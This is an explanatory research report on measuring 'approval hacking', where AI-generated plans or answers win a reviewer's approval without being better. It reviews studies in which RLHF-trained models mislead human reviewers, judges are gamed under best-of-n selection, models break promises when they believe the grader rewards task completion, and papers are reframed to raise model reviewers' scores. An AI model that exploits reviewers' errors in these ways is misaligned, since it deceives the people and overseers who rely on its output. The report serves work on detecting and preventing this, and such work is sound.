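# Measuring approval hacking in plan selection when the outcomes of plans can be checked

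## What is approval hacking in plan selection, and why is it hard to measure?

AI systems write plans, such as research proposals, marketing campaigns and sequences of movements for a robot. Usually a person or a second model reads several candidate plans and chooses one before anyone carries it out, so the choice depends on how good a plan looks in advance. Approval hacking happens when plans become more likely to be chosen without becoming better at achieving their purpose. To detect it, an experimenter has to find out how the plans turn out and compare the results with the earlier judgement.

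Suppose a language model drafts sixteen plans for a company's product launch. A manager reads them and approves the most convincing one, the sales department carries it out, and a year later the company knows how much it sold. The model is the *generator*, which writes candidate plans. The manager is the *reviewer*, who scores plans or chooses among them before execution, and the sales department is the *executor*. *Approval* is the reviewer's choice or score, given before anyone knows the outcome. A *resolvable outcome* is a result that someone can check, at once or after a delay, against a rule fixed beforehand. The launch has one if the company wrote down in advance what would count as success, such as selling 50,000 units in twelve months.

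Suppose this manager gives too much credit to bold sales forecasts. The draft with the boldest forecast of the sixteen then has an advantage unrelated to actual sales. If the model also learns from her choices, all sixteen drafts for the next launch may have bold forecasts.

In this report, "approval hacking" means a rise in approval that selecting or training for approval produces by exploiting the reviewer's errors rather than by improving the plans. The term has no fixed definition in the literature. When a manager approves a bad plan, the mistake counts as approval hacking only if selection or training made such mistakes more common. A rise in approval is not suspicious by itself, because better plans also get more approval. Approval hacking does not require intent, so the launch model need not know anything about the manager.

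Approval hacking is a kind of reward hacking, a term that Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, uses for strategies that earn a high score without being what the designers wanted. Most of Rogero's recent cases involve agents that cheat on automated tests, for instance by looking up the answers. An older case is closer to plan review. A simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball hovered in front of it instead and fooled the human observer. In approval hacking, the score is a reviewer's opinion of a plan that has not been carried out yet. An investigator can find a tampered test in the logs, but the flaws in a merely persuasive plan may not be visible until its outcome is known.

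Both are instances of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) apply the law to human approval, which they expect to become less accurate when it is the target of optimisation. The law does not predict how much less reliable a measure will become. The best-rated of four plans may well be better than a plan picked at random, but the best-rated of four thousand may be worse.

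### Two ways to press on a reviewer

*Selection pressure* is how hard someone optimises plans for approval. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n selection, in which the generator writes n candidate plans, the reviewer scores them, and the top one goes forward. For the launch, n = 16. Even though the generator doesn't change, the winner tends to be a plan that the reviewer has overrated, because overrating helps a plan win. Increasing n takes little extra effort when a model drafts the plans.

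Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this on the plans of simulated robots. Their planner sampled short sequences of actions and favoured those rated highly by the reviewer, a model trained on labels for which of two clips showed better behaviour. Harder search cut the true return by up to 76%. In a drawer-opening task, for which one of the authors had labelled 300 pairs of clips, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs and the hard settings in none. In a separate test of plain best-of-n, taking the top-rated of sixteen or more sampled actions did worse than executing a single noisy action without selection. The scorers still agreed with 75–97% of the labels held back from training, so the usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

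The other way is to train the generator on approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements, and then adjust the first model until its outputs score well with the reward model. A manager can't avoid the resulting pressure towards approval by asking for one plan instead of sixteen, because thousands of earlier judgements have already shaped the model that writes the plan.

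It is less clear that training teaches models new ways to win approval. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes models trained against an automatic checker that wrongly passed some outputs. These models earned 8.37 points more training reward, while the difference on held-out tests was 0.20 points. The errors that the checker rewarded were mostly ones the models had already made before training, and they became more frequent without changing in kind. This result is for answers rather than plans, the checker was a program, and longer training might give a different result. If the result does carry over to plans, examining the bad plans a generator writes before training on approval would give some idea of which flaws that training will make more common.

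Developers already train plan generators this way. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model trained to write research plans using rubric scores. Machine-learning experts preferred its plans to those of the original model in 70% of comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The paper counts this as an improvement in quality, and it may be one. But the experts were lenient, often crediting a rubric item when the plan addressed it only imperfectly, and they judged the plans by reading them, so their ratings don't show whether the research would have gone better.

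### The dispute over grading plans

Some AI safety researchers want more of the world's work to be organised around plan review. Eric Drexler contrasts the usual picture of advanced AI, a single opaque agent that plans and acts in private, with what he calls an open agency. In an open agency, generative models propose diverse plans, diverse and independent critics help people choose among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps, with budgets and monitoring. Others can read the plans, and Drexler notes that poorly explained ones are good candidates for rejection. Rejecting them is sensible, but it also favours well-explained plans, whether or not they are sound.

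In 2022 Alex Turner argued against a related design, in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's only aim is a high grade. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield. The actor can get a high estimate with a plan that would yield many diamonds or with one that fools the grader, and its aim gives it no reason to prefer the first. Turner compares a schoolchild who wants to work hard with one who wants to do what his mother would rate as hard work. As the second child gets cleverer, he learns what sways his mother. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so he spends more time near the gym teacher and less on his studies. On this view, making the grader smarter does not help much. Judging a plan may be easier than writing one, but not when the actor designs the plan to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Turner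 was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against intelligences at the actor's level.

Turner limits the argument in two ways. First, it concerns what an agent wants after training, and training with grades does not necessarily produce an agent that wants grades. Second, it does not apply to someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that seems best. It therefore does not apply to the sixteen launch plans, unless the model that writes them has come to aim at the manager's approval.

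In the comments, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind agreed that the argument is important for systems that search a large space of plans and execute the top-rated one, but disagreed that designers should give such systems up. Shah asked what the alternative is and why it would be safer, since any method uses some information about what is good to decide which plans survive, and that step can go wrong too. For example, a mother who tries to instil a love of hard work may get a child who loves difficulty and takes ever harder courses with ever worse grades. Shah also argued that considering only two or three plans gives no protection in itself, because something selected those plans, and that a grader need not be perfect, only robust enough that the actor cannot exploit its errors. Turner answered that an agent with slightly wrong values still tries to avoid being fooled, while an agent that wants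 high grades looks for the grader's mistakes.

Part of this disagreement is about facts: how large a reviewer's exploitable errors are, and how strongly a given generator exploits them. This matters in practice because some safety methods deliberately rely on approval. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for one step at a time, using an overseer's forward-looking approval and no reward from later outcomes. This keeps the agent from learning long schemes that score well for reasons its overseers cannot understand, but it also means the method relies entirely on the overseer's foresight to account for later outcomes.

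There is now some evidence on Turner's first caveat, whether training with grades produces models that track the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies on invented documents so that some believed the grader rewards finishing the task and others believed it rewards honesty. Copies of a late checkpoint broke an explicit promise in order to finish a coding task 87% of the time when they believed the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they believed it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is an actual example of a model that tracks its grader, although the graders were automated and nobody was choosing among plans.

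### What happened with answers

The best-known test with human reviewers used answers rather than plans, and its models were small and old by today's standards. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers judged these answers and had three minutes for each. In the programming task, the model wrote Python code, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, 34 on average. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Reviewers in both tasks were paid more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

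The rewards used in training imitated human approval. For reading, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one built from human judgements of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program. In all three set-ups, approval rose and correctness barely changed. The table gives the reviewers' overall error rate and their *false approval rate*, which for answers is the share of wrong outputs that they approve.

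| Set-up in Wen and colleagues | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain their mistakes. The wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers thought of. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors fooled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

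The reading results deserve much less weight. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. A model trained this way cannot learn to be right, so it can only learn to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full text, switched to a newer base model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

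For programming, they found milder truncation, in about a third of the problems. In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming effect. Wen and colleagues reply there that truncation is common in practice, and that hiding the passage imitates reviewers with no time to check a long source. The second point partly applies to plan review, where few managers check every figure. But hiding the passage also means that the reading result is about models and reviewers who lack the facts. The programming result is better evidence that approval can diverge from correctness, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

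### Why plans are harder

Wen and colleagues had an answer key for every item, but the launch manager has to wait a year for a single result, and by then the company may be using a different model.

A plan's outcome depends on more than its quality. The skill of the sales team or a competitor's price cut can also determine whether it succeeds. Approval affects the outcome too, because the chosen plan gets the budget and the attention. If ordinary plans succeeded 50% of the time and approval-hacked ones 40%, the difference would matter to any company, but a conventional statistical test would need nearly 400 launches of each kind to have a good chance of detecting it.

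The other fifteen plans usually get no outcome, so whether the chosen plan succeeds or fails, nobody learns whether another, perhaps duller, draft would have done better. The *approval-outcome gap* is the difference between how good the approved plans were judged to be and how well they did, measured on the same scale. If a manager predicted 50,000 sales and the plan got 35,000, the gap is 15,000 sales. But if the manager only called the plan convincing, the gap can't be calculated, because there is no predicted figure to compare with the outcome.

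This failure would also do the most damage where feedback is weak in this way. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* raises the possibility that AI systems doing safety research could come to favour solutions that look promising over ones that work.

Researchers can get outcomes sooner, or get more of them, in several ways. They can give the plans to an executor in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where an automatic test checks the result. They can also use simulated worlds and games, where every candidate plan can start from the same position and run many times. They can carry out research proposals that reviewers have already scored, or some of the plans that the reviewer turned down. They can record approvals now and grade them once the outcomes are known, as forecasters do with predictions. When they can't get outcomes, they can instead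 ask experts who know more than the reviewer to judge the plans.

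## How can an experiment tell approval hacking from ordinary reviewer error?

The plans a reviewer approves usually do worse than the reviewer expected. This shortfall alone does not show approval hacking, because it also appears when an unbiased reviewer picks the best-looking of several plans. To show approval hacking, an experimenter has to know how large a shortfall ordinary error produces, and then find an effect that ordinary error would not produce.

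### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its simplest example, three options are each worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. Each estimate is unbiased, and the bias comes only from choosing the highest. When the true values lie 1 apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, but the winning estimate is still too high by 0.54 on average, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original figures.

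The same reasoning applies to the sixteen launch plans. Suppose the true value of a plan, V, follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The manager's error, U, follows another one, independent of V, and her approval is A = V + U. Approval then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the best-rated plan has an expected approval of 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50. A standard formula gives the expected value of a plan with a known approval:

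expected V given A = A × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(U)) = A / 2

On average, half of the winning plan's approval comes from its quality and half from luck, so the plan's expected value is about 1.25. The manager will be disappointed, but she chose well, since a plan picked at random has an expected value of 0.

| Candidate plans (n) | Approval of the best-rated plan | Its true value | Gap | True value of the best plan available |
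|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.34 |

The gap grows with n even though nobody is gaming anything, so a gap doesn't prove approval hacking, even if it grows. If the manager knew the two variances, she could remove the disappointment by halving every score, a simple case of the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler propose. She would still pick the same plan, because halving all the scores doesn't change their order.

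In a sense, selection exploits the manager's errors here too, since half of the rise in approval is luck. But these errors have no pattern that a generator could learn. If a second manager with independent errors read only the winning plan, she would rate it 1.25 on average, and the overrating would disappear. But if both managers overrated bold forecasts, the second rating would stay high too. A fresh rating of the winner is therefore an easy way to detect one-off misjudgements, but it can't detect a weakness that reviewers share.

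Two patterns in the outcomes can reveal a shared weakness. The first is that approval keeps rising under more selection pressure while value levels off or falls, unlike in the table, where the two rise together. The extra approval then no longer comes from better plans. The second is that the reviewer approves a growing share of the plans that fail.

### When more selection stops helping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known early measurement of the first sign in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model's scores as the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models on preference labels from the large model, used them to pick the best of n answers, with n up to 60,000, and scored the chosen answers with the large model. As n increased, the true score rose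 at first and then fell. They measured the amount of selection as d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n) and found that the true score followed the curve d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β), where α and β depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

Gao and colleagues also pointed out that independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall, because value would then have kept rising, as in the table above. Either the errors had a different distribution or they depended on what the answers contained. The generators were GPT-3 models and no person judged the answers, so the study is mainly of historical interest for plan review. The term "overoptimisation" is still used, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies it only to cases where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Approval hacking is broader because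 it also includes cases where approval rises and value stays flat.

A later paper, *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), explains when the fall should happen if the generator never changes. When the reviewer's errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, value keeps rising. With Laplace errors, which are large somewhat more often, it levels off. If the reviewer occasionally makes enormous mistakes, value eventually drops back to that of a randomly chosen candidate, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from an enormous mistake than an excellent candidate. If the errors instead depend on quality, with the reviewer most erratic about the worst candidates, even normally distributed errors can make the winner worse than a random pick.

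A flat or falling curve shows that the reviewer's errors are driving the choice, but not that the generator has learned anything about the reviewer. Such curves seem uncommon at moderate pressure. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers per question. The top-rated eighth of answers was worse than average in only six combinations, all involving the same set of programming problems. In the worst case, taking the top-rated of 32 programs produced a correct program 17 percentage points less often than taking one at random.

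Where the curve turns depends on how common the overrated flaw is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) solves a toy case exactly for n up to 4,096. When the scorer overrates outputs that the generator rarely produces, selection first raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 as n grows, then lowers it towards 0.10. When the scorer overrates the most common output, the true reward falls from the start. In the launch example, a flaw found in half of all drafts would already do harm when choosing between two, while a flaw found in one draft in a thousand would hardly matter when choosing among sixteen. Gui and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the result of choosing from n candidates depends mainly on how the reviewer treats the top 1/n of them. A test with 16 plans per task is therefore no evidence about what happens with 1,000.

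### Four measures

The formulas below use A for approval and V for the value of the outcome, on the same scale where the two are subtracted.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Approval-outcome gap | average A of the approved plans − average V of the same plans |
| False approval rate | failing plans that the reviewer approves ÷ all failing plans |
| Within-task correlation | correlation between (A − the task's average A) and (V − the task's average V) |
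| Recovery | (V of the reviewer's choice − V of a random choice) ÷ (V of the best choice − V of a random choice) |

If the reviewer only says yes or no and a plan either succeeds or fails, the gap is the share of plans the reviewer approves minus the share that succeed.

To learn whether a generator has become better at getting bad plans approved, an experimenter should compute the false approval rate on all the plans it writes, before anyone selects among them. Among plans that have already won a selection, the rate rises with n even when the reviewer's errors are harmless, because a failing plan can win only if the reviewer has overrated it.

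The other two measures describe how useful the reviewer is for choosing. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the reviewer captures. In the worked example it is 71% at every n, the same as the correlation between approval and value. People often compute the correlation over all tasks together, which can be badly misleading because some tasks are easier than others. If a manager rates every plan for a popular product highly and every plan for an unpopular one poorly, her ratings will match actual sales well, but she may not know which of the sixteen plans for the popular product is best.

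Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this for answers rather than plans, with a model as the reviewer. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers to each prompt. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Recovery was 21%, and GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

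Ties were part of the problem, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, recovery on a set of 7,000 pairs rose from 21% to 61%. But some of those pairs were very easy, and the advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates and a limited budget.

Recalibrating the scores, much like halving them, improved the overall correlation but barely changed recovery. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the good answers apart. Padding a set of plans with obviously bad ones will likewise make the reviewer look better at judging plans than it is.

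Landesberg repeated the test with five models on 500 prompts. Within-prompt correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 and recovery from 19% to 69%, so the two were close to equal, as in the worked example. The reference scores were ratings rather than outcomes. Nobody had trained a generator against any of these reviewers, so a recovery of 21% reflects a weak reviewer and is not evidence of approval hacking.

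### The control arms

The simplest comparison is random selection, in which the experimenter picks one of the candidate plans at random and carries it out. If the reviewer's choices do no better than random ones, the reviewer adds nothing, and if they do worse, the reviewer is favouring the worse plans. Without this comparison, the experimenter can't tell whether poor outcomes come from a reviewer who chooses badly or a generator that writes only bad plans.

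Oracle selection means carrying out every candidate plan and counting the best result, which shows how much there was to gain. Value that stays flat as n rises can be a sign of approval hacking, but it may only mean that the candidates were about equally good, in which case oracle selection will not beat random selection either. If each plan runs only once, the best of sixteen results is partly luck. This optimizer's curse inflates the oracle's score and makes the reviewer's recovery look too low. If plans can run several times, the experimenter can use some runs to pick the oracle's plan and the others to score it.

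An experimenter needs to test several levels of selection pressure because the evidence lies in how value changes as approval rises. This doesn't take separate experiments. With outcomes for 64 candidates per task, the experimenter can calculate the average result of choosing from 2, 4 or 16 of them, a shortcut that Gao and colleagues also used. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "hacking threshold" as the point beyond which more selection lowers the true reward, and argues that under its assumptions there is at most one. If so, a few well-spaced levels are enough to locate it roughly, provided it lies within the range tested.

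When the generator is also learning, the reviewer has to stay the same. Otherwise, approval may rise only because the reviewer has become more lenient. An experimenter can easily freeze a model reviewer by using the same copy and the same instructions on plans from before and after training. Human reviewers can't be frozen, because they get tired and learn. The nearest equivalent is to mix old and new plans in random order without telling the reviewers which are which, as Wen and colleagues did with answers.

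Training can also make plans longer, tidier or more confident regardless of what it rewards. To help separate these side effects from the effect of rewarding approval, an experiment can include a second generator that gets the same tasks and amount of training as the approval-trained one but is rewarded according to whether its plans work. If the false approval rate rises for both generators, the rise is not specific to rewarding approval. This comparison is hard to run for plans because each training example needs an outcome, and it is infeasible for year-long launches.

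### The same plan with a different pitch

The last arm changes how a plan is presented but not the plan itself. The closest existing experiment used finished research papers instead of plans, with models as reviewers. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, built a system that revises a paper for up to eight rounds, reads the reviews after each round, and keeps a revision only if the reviews improve. The system could rewrite the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase the methods, but it could not change the data, figures, equations or numerical results. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of the papers gained at least one point.

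Some of this gain may come from the optimizer's curse, because the system kept the best-reviewed version. But repeated reviews of the same paper typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.28 points, so luck cannot explain much of the gain.

Whether the higher scores were undeserved is less clear, because a clearer paper is easier to understand and use. Yang and colleagues accept that clarity can deserve some credit, but they point out that ordinary polishing helped least, while changing how the paper was positioned relative to earlier work helped most. In one case, the reviewer had criticised a paper for testing its method on only two datasets. The revised paper called the same two datasets "complementary data regimes". The reviewer then listed them as a strength, and the score rose from 3 to 6, although a milder form of the criticism remained.

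However, the edits changed more than presentation. The system could delete admissions of weakness, which reviewers have good reason to want. In a blind check, human readers compared the original and revised versions on a scale from 0 (materially different) to 2. The experimental set-up scored 1.93, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97, so the edits changed what the papers claimed about the same evidence. The study is therefore good evidence that framing affects scores, but weaker evidence that the reviewers rewarded style alone.

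The outcomes of plans could settle part of this question. Clear writing should raise approval of good plans and lower approval of bad ones, because it also makes flaws easier to see, whereas persuasive writing raises approval of both. The experimenter can therefore write a plain and a polished version of each plan, with identical steps, budget and forecasts, and check whether the polished version increases recovery or just the false approval rate. Carrying out both versions would also be worthwhile, since a sales team may do better with instructions it understands, which would make the clearer plan the better one.

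### A full example with answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) combines most of these arms in one study. It uses answers to school mathematics problems and a model as the reviewer, but its design is a useful template for experiments on plans.

Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write several answers to each problem and then judge them without an answer key. Zhou trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and repeated the process. An outcome check compared each final answer with the correct one, but neither the generator nor the judge saw the result, and no training used it. Zhou also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning when it wrote answers, so that it would make more mistakes.

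During training, the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy hardly changed, from 0.21 to 0.20. The gap between acceptance and accuracy therefore grew from 0.51 to 0.74. The initial 0.51 is ordinary reviewer error, and only the increase of about 0.23 is evidence of approval hacking.

The gap has a simple decomposition. Write s for the share of answers that are correct, F for the false approval rate, and M for the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Then:

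share accepted = s × (1 − M) + (1 − s) × F

gap = share accepted − s = (1 − s) × F − s × M

Before training, F was 0.65 and M was 0.04, which gives 0.79 × 0.65 − 0.21 × 0.04 ≈ 0.51. Accuracy barely changed and M was already close to zero, so nearly all of the increase had to come from F, the false approval rate, which rose to about 0.91.

The gap can't exceed 1 − s, because a judge can accept at most 100% of the answers. If 90% of a generator's plans succeed, the gap can't be larger than 0.10, even if the reviewer accepts every plan. When Zhou let the model reason, on a related set of problems where it started at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only 0.09. The large gap therefore occurs when most answers are wrong, which may well be the case for hard plans but probably isn't for routine ones.

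Zhou also used a frozen copy of the original judge on a subset of 128 problems. Its false approval rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for answers from the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.44 to 0.93 in a run with a model twice that size. The number of wrong answers stayed about the same, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. Judges that had played no part in the training shared this weakness, so a second opinion does not reveal it. The share of wrong answers accepted by a Gemma model from Google rose from 76% to 92%. When three judges from different developers had to agree, they still accepted 55%, up from 44%.

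For the outcome-trained control, Zhou kept the same data and training method but rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap changed by less than 0.01. Training on the judge's verdicts raised acceptance by 0.14 and left accuracy flat. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the judge's approval caused the problem.

Selection without any training had a similar effect. Zhou had a smaller Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judge them. When the program the judge rated highest was chosen from all 16, instead of taking just one program, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. When a Llama model from Meta judged the same programs, the gap was −0.11 under a strict instruction and 0.72 under a lenient one, so an experimenter who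 freezes a judge has to freeze the wording of its instructions too.

The effect did not always appear. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. An experimenter who trains only one generator could easily draw the wrong conclusion from either result.

### Making the reviewer commit first

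Zhou's most practical result is that the judge approved far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer first. The judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, yet it accepted most of the wrong answers. When told to recompute the solution while looking at the candidate answer, it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the candidate only if they matched. The false approval rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate throughout.

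Committing first works only if the reviewer can do the task. On the programming problems, it reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23, but slightly increased it for the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limit with a much stronger judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A search kept the programs the judge scored highest in each round and used them to produce the next. On one task, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed hidden tests. Committing first reduced both numbers to zero. On another task, it raised them from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong and the search now favored programs that agreed with it. These are only two tasks with two runs each, but the mechanism is plausible. Gozel suggests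 having the judge solve the tasks beforehand and grading its solutions with hidden tests, a check that cost pennies.

### What changes when there is no single right answer

A judge can compare its own answer to a mathematics problem with the candidate's because the problem has one answer, but two completely different launch plans can be equally good. A manager who first wrote her own plan and then approved only plans that matched it would reject plans better than her own. She could instead commit to, for example, a list of conditions that any workable plan must meet, or a forecast of what an average launch of this kind would sell. Zhou leaves committed rubrics and executable tests for open-ended work to future research, and Gozel sets subjective tasks aside because it is unclear what committing to an answer would mean for them. It is therefore an open question whether any form of committing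 first protects the review of plans.

The hidden outcome check also has to change for plans. The experimenter conceals all or part of the rule for success from the generator and the reviewer. If the rule is a threshold, such as 50,000 units, the formulas for the gap still apply, but measuring the false approval rate requires outcomes for some of the rejected plans too, because the formula divides by all failing plans, not just the approved ones.

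Luck is harder to account for. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is always wrong, but a launch plan with a 70% chance of success fails three times in ten, and a manager who approves it has made no mistake when it does. If the experimenter counts every failed plan as a false approval, even an excellent reviewer will seem to approve bad plans too easily.

### The best decision on the information given

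*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) proposes a fairer standard, which compares a decision with the best one a perfectly rational person could have made from the same information, rather than with its outcome. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a reasonable forecast of rain has decided well even if the day stays dry. The standard applies only if participants know what they need to know, including how the experimenter will score their choices. Hullman and colleagues found 39 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions that concluded people had decided badly, but only 10 of them had given participants enough information to justify that conclusion. Experimenters testing plan review should therefore tell reviewers what counts as success, how bad a failure would be, and roughly how often such plans succeed.

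Suppose a company considers 100 plans, each of which would earn $1 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. Fifty of the plans mention a pilot study, and 70% of those would succeed. The other fifty don't, and 40% of those would succeed. Nothing else in a plan's text helps to predict its outcome.

| How the company decides | Net result | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every plan without reading it | $10 million | 100% |
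| Approves exactly the plans with a pilot study | $20 million | 33% |
| Knows every outcome in advance | $55 million | 0% |

The best possible reader of these plans would earn $20 million and still approve a third of the plans that fail. Someone with perfect hindsight would earn $55 million, but comparing a reviewer with that standard would blame the reviewer for not knowing facts that nobody could have known.

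Now suppose a reviewer approves 30 of the plans with a pilot study and 20 of those without. The expected result is $8 million, less than the company would earn by approving every plan unread. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for dividing such a loss into parts. The paper studies a person choosing between their own answer and an AI's, but the method also applies to approving and rejecting plans. It compares the reviewer's result with what a perfect reader would have earned with the same number of approvals. Here that reader would approve the 50 plans with a pilot study and earn $20 million. So this reviewer approved a sensible number of plans, and the whole loss of $12 million comes from approving the wrong ones.

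This division helps show how approval hacking happened. If training teaches the generator to leave out whether a pilot study took place, even a perfect reader can no longer separate the two groups, so the best possible result falls from $20 million to $10 million although the reviewer has not become worse. If the plans still mention the pilot studies but confident writing draws reviewers towards the weaker group, the best possible result stays at $20 million and only the reviewers' result falls. Stricter rules about what a plan must disclose would help in the first case but not in the second.

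For real plans, nobody knows exactly how much a perfect reader could learn from the text. An experimenter can train a statistical model on earlier plans and their outcomes, then test how well it chooses among new ones. If the model chooses better than the reviewers, they missed useful information in the text. Otherwise, the text may contain nothing more, or the model may be too crude to find it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) extends this approach to single pieces of information, estimating how much each could improve a person's decisions. Such estimates could show which details of a plan reviewers overlook, but they would require outcomes for many similar plans.

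## What do sandboxed tasks show when reviewed plans are carried out?

In a sandbox, researchers can carry out both the chosen plan and the rejected ones, and can see an outcome within minutes. The task has to end in something a program can check, such as the answer to a question, a booking in a simulated airline system or code that passes a set of tests, which rules out tasks like a product launch.

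The basic experiment has five steps:

1. A generator writes several plans for each task.
2. Reviewers score the plans or choose among them, and the experimenter records their judgements before any plan runs.
3. The experimenter assigns plans to executors at random, whatever the reviewers thought of them.
4. Each executor carries out the assigned plan in a fresh copy of the sandbox.
5. A hidden outcome check scores the result.

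Random assignment matters because approval can affect the outcome, for instance by attracting better staff. When the experimenter assigns plans at random, any difference in success between approved and rejected plans comes from the plans or from chance. To detect approval hacking, the experimenter also has to vary the selection pressure or train the generator, as the previous section explained. The main experiments with human reviewers have done neither, so they mostly show how well people judge plans that nobody has optimised.

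### Preferred plans and helpful plans

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) came closest to this design in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They built an interface, Planorama, in which people use a language model's plan to help them answer multi-step questions. The 300 questions were either school mathematics or trivia that requires combining several facts, such as where the first tsar was born. Four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, supplied two plans for each question. The researchers told the models to make the two plans differ in detail, length and strategy, and never to give away an answer.

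Each of the 126 participants first saw both plans for a question and said which they thought would help them answer it more quickly and accurately. They then received one of the two at random, one step at a time, with a calculator for mathematics or a search tool for trivia. They had 180 seconds and could keep submitting answers, but only a correct first answer counted towards accuracy. The study produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions of the 600 plans, or about seven per plan.

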